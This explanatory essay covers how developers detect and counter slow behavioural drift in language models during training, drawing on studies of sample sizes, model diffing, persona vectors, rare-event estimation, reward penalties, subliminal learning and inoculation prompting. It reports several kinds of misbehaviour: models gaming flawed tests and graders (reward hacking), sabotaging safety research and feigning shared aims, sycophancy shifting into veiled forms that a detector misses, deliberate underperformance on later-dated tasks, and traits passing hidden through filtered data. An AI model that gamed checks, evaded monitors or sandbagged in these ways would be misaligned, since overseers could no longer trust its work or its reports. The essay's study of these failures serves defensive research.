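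The record supports the second view on how much harm the habit did, but not yet on how easily OpenAI could fix it. Although creature words were unusually easy to count, the habit persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 before OpenAI removed the reward. The published figures also don't cover any model that OpenAI trained from the start without that reward and on filtered data, which would be needed to show whether a fix lasts.

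## Why single outputs do not show the drift, and what does

Amplification changes how often or how strongly a model does something, and a single answer gives almost no information about either. An answer that mentions gremlins could come from a model that mentions them in 0.1% of its answers or in half of them. A developer needs many answers from at least two points in training to see the drift, and may need tens of thousands if the behaviour is rare.

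### How many answers it takes

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the gremlin rate is still 0.1% or that it has doubled to 0.2%. A gremlin in the next answer would raise the odds of a doubling to 2 to 1, but at least 99.8% of answers contain no gremlin, and one such answer only lowers the odds to 0.999 to 1. Even 300 answers in a row without a gremlin would only lower them to about 0.74 to 1.

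Statisticians usually plan a comparison so that it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects a real change 80% of the time. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the average *p̄*, the number of answers needed from each checkpoint is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The developer needs about 23,500 answers per checkpoint to tell a rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, about 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%, and about 435 to tell 5% from 10%. A habit that grows slowly and then suddenly therefore spends most of the run at the low rates that are hardest to measure.

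Finding no gremlins is also weak evidence. If 1% of a model's answers contain gremlins, a sample of 300 answers will contain none about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if *n* answers contain no gremlins, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

These figures hold only if the answers are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models the same questions in several wordings and found that the similarity of the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which increases the necessary sample by the same factor. Kaplan also points out that one well-known test of misaligned behaviour has only eight questions, so it provides only eight independent observations, however many answers the experimenters collect.

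### Small steps and a fixed baseline

Intensity is just as hard to see from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the strangeness of answers follows a normal distribution, and its mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations between checkpoints. A judge who sees one answer from each checkpoint and picks the stranger one will pick the later checkpoint's answer with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 52.8\%$$

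where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It takes about 2,500 such judgements to distinguish this from guessing. If the judge's perception of strangeness adds errors as large as the real variation between answers, it takes about 5,000.

After 20 steps of the same size, the mean has moved by two standard deviations. An accurate judge comparing an answer from this checkpoint with one from the first picks the later answer 92% of the time, and about ten judgements are enough to detect the drift. The table also shows the same calculation for a habit that starts in 1% of answers and becomes a tenth more common at every checkpoint, reaching 6.7% after 20 steps.

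| Change at each checkpoint | Sample needed to detect one step | Sample needed to detect 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rate rises by a tenth, starting from 1% | 163,000 answers per checkpoint | 180 answers per checkpoint |
| Intensity rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 2,500 judgements | 10 judgements |

Developers should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed early one. If they only compare it with the previous checkpoint, they can approve all 20 steps and still end up with a very different model. The KL penalty has the same weakness when developers keep replacing the reference model.

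*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in a measurement larger than a chosen threshold, and suggests standard statistical methods for finding the checkpoint where it happens. These methods suit a sudden jump, but under slow drift every step can stay below the threshold, and no single checkpoint marks the change.

Each time developers test a new checkpoint, they also have to rerun the early one on the same questions under the same conditions. When Kaplan ran an unchanged model on different server instances, the results varied by up to about three percentage points. A developer who compared new measurements with figures saved months earlier could mistake such a difference for drift.

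Kaplan's method therefore includes a null test, in which every model answers all the questions twice, so the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needs, 2 of 40 models showed a significant difference, which matches the 5% expected by chance. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the method could detect changes as small as 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The automatic classifier that labelled the answers caused only 2 to 16% of the variability, so asking more questions would improve precision much more than using a better classifier.

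### Why ordinary checks can pass

Every answer a drifting model writes may be acceptable on its own. If reviewers read answers one at a time and check whether each is correct, helpful and safe, they will pass a laptop answer that mentions a gremlin. They will still pass it when half of all answers mention gremlins, because they aren't checking how often gremlins appear.

The training score doesn't reveal the drift either. If a reward model scores responses slightly higher when they mention gremlins, the policy's average score rises as gremlins spread, so the drift looks like progress. OpenAI contrasts the creature words with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. A separate test has the same weakness if it rewards the same behaviour as the reward model, which the GPT-4o user tests probably did.

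Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect drift, because a constant bias cancels when the same judge rates the model before and after a change. This holds for errors unrelated to the drift, but if the judge's bias favours the behaviour that is spreading, the comparison shows the drift as an improvement.

A developer can also count only the behaviours somebody has thought to look for, while searching everything produces false alarms. If a program compares the frequency of 10,000 words between two checkpoints and flags each difference that passes the usual 5% test, it will flag about 500 words by chance alone. A test strict enough to avoid nearly all false alarms needs a sample about 3.7 times as large, so telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes roughly 87,000 answers per checkpoint.

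A more efficient method is to search one set of answers for candidate differences, then test the best 20 on fresh answers. The test needs only about 45,000 answers per checkpoint, though the search uses answers too. Many researchers instead control the false discovery rate, which means they accept that a small share of the differences they report, typically 5%, will be false.

### Tracking known behaviours on real conversations

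The most direct way to track a behaviour that already has a name is to measure its rate at every checkpoint, as OpenAI did with the creature words. The measured rate depends on the prompts. Test prompts written to provoke bad behaviour show whether a model can misbehave, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to get more realistic prompts. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automatic grader then counts misbehaviour in these answers. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check their forecasts.

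The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories for which OpenAI also had a set of difficult test prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

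Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same, although it did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked.

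Researchers outside the company can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in place of private traffic. OpenAI calls the resulting predictions "surprisingly accurate", while Williams and colleagues describe them as informative but weaker than those from private data.

### Comparing rewards on the same task

A developer can also look for the cause of drift before the behaviour spreads. OpenAI's audit of creature words such as "gremlin" compared the rewards for outputs with and without those words on the same task. Across different tasks, outputs with the words would score higher even if the words had no effect on the reward, because some prompts both invite playful answers and tend to earn high scores.

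This comparison can detect small differences in score. If gremlin answers score 0.04 higher and scores for the same task have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 390 answers of each kind are enough to detect the gap. A habit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts would need about 390,000 rollouts to supply 390 examples, but large training runs produce far more. Reflection AI reports that reinforcement learning for Beam generated over 100 million rollouts. Such a habit would appear in about 100,000 of them, and every rollout already has a score.

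The comparison shows that answers mentioning gremlins score higher, but not that the word itself raises the score. To test this, a developer could replace "gremlin" with a plain word and score the edited answer again. If the score stays the same, the scorer is probably rewarding playfulness, and the model's use of the word may later decline without intervention.

This method misses growth that happens without any reward gap. For example, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours can increase its lead, and answers can get longer because of how the original GRPO averages its loss.

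### Letting a language model propose differences

Neither method finds a habit that nobody has named. To find one, researchers give a language model answers from two versions of another model and ask it to describe how the answers differ. The descriptions are guesses, so researchers need to test them on other answers.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this in four steps:

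1. They group prompts by subject and collect answers from both versions.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and writes a description of the difference.
3. Another language model reads this description and a single new answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each version.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two versions, with the false discovery rate held at 5%.

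To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the search four times for each persona. Every search produced at least one description that matched the persona, even though all the prompts were about other subjects. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona.

The differences between the planted personas and the original were large. A randomly chosen answer from the altered copy received a score that fit the persona better than one from the original 94% of the time. This is the same kind of measure as the judge's 52.8% in the strangeness example. Under the same assumptions, 94% corresponds to a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations, more than the 20 small steps combined. Success with planted personas therefore doesn't show that the method would detect a single step.

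The method also found changes that nobody had planted. After an edit to ten facts stored in Llama 3 8B, some of them related to Albania, the model drifted towards Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated questions and presented entertainers as political figures. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change. But Pope and colleagues warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. If a habit appears in 1% of answers, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of containing it.

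*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. In the autoencoder approach, both versions of a model answer the same prompts, a third model reads all the answers, and the autoencoder finds the features that are active more often on one version's answers.

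Both approaches found that the newer of two Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite releases used more tables. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model described the change as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method identified the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. The two approaches were about equally accurate overall.

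Kempf and colleagues used only the models' answers. Researchers with access to the weights can look for internal features that one model has and the other lacks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends this as a first step in finding unknown changes, followed by other tests.

### Reading traits from a model's internal activity

Another approach measures personality traits inside the model. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to show the opposite. In each case they average its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with the trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used such directions to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning.

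If **d** is the direction for a trait and **h** is the model's average activation over a fixed set of prompts, the drift at checkpoint *k* is

$$\Delta s_k = (\mathbf{h}_k - \mathbf{h}_0)\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

Zero represents the model before fine-tuning, so the baseline is fixed. Every prompt gives a measurement, so this method doesn't depend on a rare answer appearing.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tracked seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the training data contained bad advice or insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. They fitted a program to predict this percentage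 from the seven trait measurements, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs with different data.

The program missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A single direction for "evil", built in the style of *Persona Vectors*, missed 3.7% and raised false alarms on 25.5%. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the seven-trait alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour. It came earlier in four runs and later in four, so it was mainly a low-effort substitute for testing the answers and rarely an early warning.

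The program also transferred poorly in some cases. When fitted to smaller models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a model with 14 billion parameters. Refitting it on that model's data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Nghiem and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and leave open whether reinforcement learning produces the same patterns.

Trait names can mislead. When Kaplan fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice, its power-seeking reading moved about twice as far as it later did on harmful advice, yet the model didn't behave worse. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares fine-tuned models using directions with names such as "evil" and "humorous", and likewise warns against treating them as independent psychological assessments. Researchers also have to choose the traits in advance. Nobody would have built a direction for goblins, though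 one for playfulness might have registered the change that led to the creature words.

### Asking people again

New human judgements of the trained policy's answers can reveal qualities that the reward model scores highly but people don't prefer. Reflection AI, for example, collects such judgements of Beam's latest checkpoints every two weeks. Refitting the reward model is based on the same idea.

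Asking people which answer is better is a poor way to detect a small habit. If they prefer the gremlin answer 51 times in 100, it takes almost 20,000 judgements to distinguish this from no preference. Such ratings also miss habits that people enjoy in a single answer but would dislike in every answer, and they may miss flattery for this reason.

Developers could instead show people a set of answers from each checkpoint and ask which set is stranger. If the checkpoints differ by 0.1 standard deviations and each set has 50 answers, a person who judged the averages accurately would be right 69% of the time, compared with 52.8% when comparing single answers. About 50 judgements would then be enough to detect the difference. People would make fewer judgements this way but would still have to read about 2,500 answers from each checkpoint. For drift over 20 steps, a few answers from the first and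 last checkpoints would be enough.

### Estimating very rare behaviours

Some behaviours matter even when they are so rare that counting them is impractical. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate, a developer needs about a million answers. Automated searches for harmful prompts find examples much faster, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure isn't the same as estimating its probability. A search can find more failures in a later checkpoint just because the search method was better.

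Rare-event methods estimate a small probability as the product of larger ones. To estimate how often answers are extremely long, for example, a program keeps the prompts that gave the longest 10% of answers. It then makes variations on those prompts, accepting only those whose answers are at least as long as the shortest one kept. It keeps the top 10% of these and repeats. If three rounds each keep 10%, and 30% of the final answers are extremely long, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

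*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often 12 models write excessively long answers, and how often 10 of them write repetitive ones. An estimate took as few as 200 answers. The method requires only the models' answers, but it draws prompts from an artificial distribution, so the figures don't measure rates in ordinary use. They could still show whether a behaviour had become more common between two checkpoints under the same artificial prompts.

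*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts similar techniques from statistical physics. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) checks its estimates against direct sampling for an event with a probability of about 9 in 100,000. The step-by-step approach works best for behaviours that come in degrees. An answer either contains the word "gremlin" or doesn't, so a simple word check gives the program no intermediate steps to use.

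A developer who has the weights can read the probability of a single word directly, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the probability of "gremlin" after "there may be a little" doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer can see this by comparing one reading from each checkpoint. But the readings apply only to that text, and the habit may have grown in other contexts.

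### Conditions nobody sampled

All these methods depend on the conditions under which the model runs. Kaplan gives an example with Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then measured how much less often they declined resources or access they didn't need than a copy trained only on correct advice did.

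| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged when tested with reasoning on, but showed a large change with reasoning off. The interval around the first result was already narrow, so a larger sample with reasoning on would not have revealed the change. This drift came from supervised fine-tuning on examples without written reasoning, so drift from reinforcement learning might not depend on the reasoning setting in the same way.

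The choice of prompts can also hide a behaviour. Kempf and colleagues tested their two methods on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is female. Neither method found the assumption. Only a few of the prompts gave the model occasion to reveal it, and even then it rarely did.

Suppose a model mentions gremlins only under a setting used in 1 of 10,000 conversations, where they appear in 30% of answers. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about three gremlin answers. A developer who tested that setting directly would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one in ten answers. Testing each personality, language, tool and reasoning setting separately is therefore much more efficient than drawing one large random sample, but it covers only the settings the developer knows to test.

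Replaying real conversations adds whatever users have already done to that list, within the limits of the data. In their main experiments, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments, those from business customers and those in Codex, where OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins.

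## What happened when the reward, the data or the starting model was changed

Attempts to stop a drift in a model's behaviour also test explanations of it. If a reward gap makes gremlins spread, closing the gap should stop the spread. If reused outputs pass the habit to the next model, filtering those outputs should weaken it. Developers and researchers have tried changing the reward, the reused data, the training prompt and the starting model.

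### A penalty that cancels the drift

Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. They require the trained policy to agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. Among the policies that meet this condition, they pick the one closest in KL divergence to the optimum of ordinary training. They prove that subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer makes this policy the optimum of the same training.

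The size of λ follows from the exponential tilt. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(*sr*) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀. The penalty multiplies them by a further e^(−*s*λ), so the odds stay where they were if

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and needs no penalty.

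If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, λ equals the gap between the two rewards. If rewards vary within either group, λ can differ from the gap. With the figures from the earlier gremlin example (a gap of 0.04, standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.15, and a tilt strength of 10), λ is about 0.13, more than three times the gap. With a penalty of 0.04, agreement would still rise from 25% to 44%.

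The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change which agreeing answers training favours, or which corrections it favours. It also doesn't make the model less sycophantic than the reference model. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, or the model would learn to contradict users who are right.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computing power, and the values might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It stops average agreement from rising, although agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They prove that the correction is optimal but did not train a model with it.

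An earlier experiment tested a cruder penalty. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They scaled the probe's score to vary about three quarters as much as the reward, then subtracted it from the reward. A chatbot then commented on 300 poems, sometimes after the user had claimed to like or dislike the poem. Best-of-*N* selection chose each comment from up to 32 versions.

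Choosing from more versions made the comments depend more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward and less with the penalty. The experiment changed only the reward, so it is good evidence that the reward caused the increase. But it involved no reinforcement learning, and Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss in answer quality to later work.

### Beam's graders and changed rewards

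During an actual training project, Reflection AI corrected a reward to reduce the needless questions that Beam had learned to ask from tasks with a simulated user. It added two graders to the reward for ordinary conversations. One checked for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and the model's praise for its own answer. The other checked for missing content, for example when the model asked for clarification or refused instead of answering.

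The developers compared the graders' flags with human labels and weighted each kind of flag by how often it was right. Each grader produced a factor that multiplied the main reward. A factor of 0.75, for instance, would lower a score of 0.8 to 0.6 but a score of 0.2 only to 0.15, so a needless question takes more points from a good answer than from a bad one.

Reflection AI reports that the penalties reduced follow-up questions and requests for clarification, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe a matching run without the graders. Its forecasts are stronger evidence, since changes to the reward suppressed unwanted habits roughly as the growth equation predicted.

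According to the same equation, removing a reward gap stops the rewarded behaviour from increasing but does not reduce it. If gremlins appear in 60% of answers when the scorer stops giving those answers higher scores, the rate stays at 60%. The rate falls only if the gap becomes negative or a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model that produces fewer gremlins.

### When the detector misses something

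Every such penalty depends on a detector. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can agree with a user implicitly or by choosing which facts to mention, and that training a model against a detector may lead it to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Suppose 20% of answers openly agree with a false belief, 5% agree in a veiled way and 75% correct the user. Both kinds of agreement receive 0.1 more reward than corrections, and the tilt strength is 10. The detector finds only open agreement, and the developers subtract 0.1 from the reward for each answer it flags.

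| | Open agreement (detected) | Veiled agreement (missed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| After one run | 18% | 13% | 31% |
| After five runs, each with a new reference model | 2% | 89% | 91% |

The penalty helps at first, since total agreement would have reached 48% after one run without it. But it removes only the advantage of open agreement, so veiled agreement takes over. After five runs, a developer who relied on the detector would think sycophancy had almost disappeared.

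Something similar happened when Reflection AI trained Beam to express the right amount of confidence. The first reward had five levels, from a confident correct answer down to a wrong one, with separate levels for hedged answers. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection AI replaced the five levels with three (correct, declined and wrong), counted hedged answers as declined, and instructed the judge to penalise empty answers and lists of possible answers.

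Training can also reward a model for passing a check without doing the task. A program can verify that a response follows an instruction such as a word limit, but Beam's developers found that models trained only on this check got around the user's actual request. They therefore also required a judge to confirm that the answer addressed the request. For professional tasks such as writing reports, one judge looked for shortcuts during training and gave them no reward, while separate audits searched finished work for shortcuts the judge had missed. The developers removed tasks with exploitable graders until they had repaired the graders.

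### Filtering outputs before reuse

Filtering the training data reduces how much of a behaviour one model passes on to the next. OpenAI removed examples with creature words from its training data when it withdrew the reward that favoured them. If the reward had stayed, the filter would mainly have delayed the increase in those words. For instance, if filtering lowered a new model's gremlin rate from 1% to 0.1%, then under the growth equation the rate would still reach 10%, but would take about ten times as long.

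A filter also can't be relied on to remove everything that the old model passes on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model has an instruction to love cats, and continues lists of three-digit numbers.
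2. A program discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student model, which never sees the instruction, learns to imitate the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher takes one small training step that lowers a loss *L*, which measures how far the model is from loving cats. The student starts from the same weights and takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated prompts. If *J* describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the student's step changes *L* by

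$$\Delta L \propto -\lVert J\,\nabla L\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The right-hand side can't be positive, so imitation never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently, and this guarantee no longer holds.

In the cat experiment, however, the teacher has an instruction instead of changed weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why the result is similar. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a closely matching shift. When researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

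### When hidden traits pass on

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The transfer was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the standing instructions used in training, and in 12.9% without them. The rate before training was 8.9%.

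In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting weights. They counted a student as a success if it preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (points) |
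|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is much weaker. The models in this experiment were far smaller than commercial ones, and students that trained longer often acquired more of the preference but wrote worse text.

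Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher generated each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random at those frequencies. These lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A developer could detect this signal by counting numbers, but would have no obvious reason to connect it with an animal.

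Transfer took less training when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text. Reflection AI used this method to merge the two versions of Beam into one model, and all three came from the same checkpoint. The merge was meant to pass on the behaviour of both versions, but using this method with a shared checkpoint could also pass on unintended habits.

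Checking the student model for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing ways to prevent the transfer require developers to know which trait is involved.

Hidden transfer alone doesn't appear to amplify a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains in which each student became the next teacher. Where the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations but didn't disappear. A reward could turn this slow loss into growth. If each new model inherits 70% of its predecessor's odds of showing a habit, 17% of the original odds remain after five generations without a reward. With a reward gap of 0.04 and a KL coefficient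 of 0.1, each reinforcement fine-tuning run multiplies the odds by about 1.5, just enough to outweigh the loss.

### Rewording the training prompt

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with flawed checks. The models learned to pass the checks without solving the problems. They also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had not rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

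The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to reword the training prompt to describe exploiting the checks as acceptable. The models still exploited them, but the other misbehaviour no longer spread. The usual explanation is that an exploit normally counts as disobedience, so rewarding it also reinforces a general tendency to disobey. If the prompt permits the exploit, using it is no longer disobedient.

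Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the result with Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions failed, then trained the model with GRPO. They ran each condition five times and measured misbehaviour with ten scores, including two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail somebody or frame a colleague.

Misbehaviour rose as the model learned the exploits, which eventually appeared in nearly all its answers. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned them. With the reworded prompt, the model learned the exploits but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had not learned them. Closing the loopholes in the tests prevented both the exploits and the wider misbehaviour.

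These comparisons are unusually informative about cause, because the researchers change only the prompt or the checks and keep the model and tasks the same. They show that rewarding the exploit makes it spread, and that the training context affects which other behaviours spread with it. But the remedy doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour, so that it appears only in certain contexts.

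### Changing the model before the run

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents claiming that exploiting flawed checks helps developers find the flaws. Afterwards, the model expressed this view in interviews and defended it in debates.

With the documents, nearly every run learned the exploits within 10 to 15 steps, faster and more reliably than without the documents. The models also misbehaved more, with combined misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned the exploits without documents or a reworded prompt. The faster learning fits the growth equation, since the documents explained the exploits and presented them favourably, which probably made the model try them more often from the start. The extra misbehaviour is harder to explain,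 but Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between exploits and bad behaviour instead of replacing it.

Raising the starting rate of a wanted behaviour worked better. Reflection AI trained Beam on examples of declining to answer questions it couldn't answer before rewarding it for doing this. The company took the examples from an earlier checkpoint's answers, because another model would know different facts. For reinforcement learning, it discarded every question on which 16 sampled answers all earned the same reward, since every answer's advantage would have been zero.

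The training also made Beam decline more consistently. Of the questions it declined after brief reasoning, the share it answered wrongly after long reasoning fell from 41% to 12%. The combination works, but Reflection AI doesn't report a run without the initial examples, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

Beam's developers also rewrote the reasoning in the SFT examples for conversations to make it shorter and less formulaic. The model's conversational rating before reinforcement learning stayed the same, but it then rose much faster with the same training recipe, which Reflection AI calls surprising. One possible reason is that the rewritten examples made the model's answers more varied, which an average score wouldn't show, and so gave the reward more to distinguish between.

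A model trained to avoid a behaviour before reinforcement fine-tuning may still show it on new subjects. Papadatos and Freedman report that Wei and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by training on examples whose correct answers didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by 20% on the kind of question used in the examples, but the improvement did not extend to questions about philosophy or politics.

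A behaviour built into the starting model can persist despite rewards aimed at removing it. Barzdukas and colleagues used SFT to train a model to do well on tasks labelled with one year and underperform on tasks labelled with later years. Reinforcement learning on tasks from 2025 improved its results for that year but not for 2026 or 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 still didn't improve its results for 2027. Because they designed the model to behave this way, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common.

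### What developers must know beforehand

The options differ most in how much developers have to find out before they can use them.

| Change | What developers must know | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the behaviour | The behaviour and a way to detect it | Undetected forms can spread instead |
| Filter reused outputs | The behaviour and a way to detect it | Hidden traits can pass through the filter |
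| Change the behaviour's rate before the run | The behaviour | The effect can be limited to similar prompts, or backfire |
| Reword the training prompt | The kind of exploit that the model may learn | The exploit itself remains |
| Repair or withdraw the reward | The faulty reward | Existing habits can remain |
| Strengthen the KL penalty, combine reward models or collect new human judgements | Neither | Biases shared by the scorers or labellers remain |

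Only the general measures in the last row can be used before anyone has noticed a problem, but a KL penalty also holds back improvements the developers want. Rewording the prompt requires less knowledge than adding a penalty, although Jose and Stastny cite earlier work by Jose in which complex traits needed specific wording.

Finding the faulty reward takes more work than listing unwanted words, but fixing it addresses more of the unwanted behaviour. A filter for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed mentions of raccoons and pigeons, which OpenAI identified later. Removing the reward that favoured creatures ends that advantage for all of them, including any that OpenAI had not yet found.
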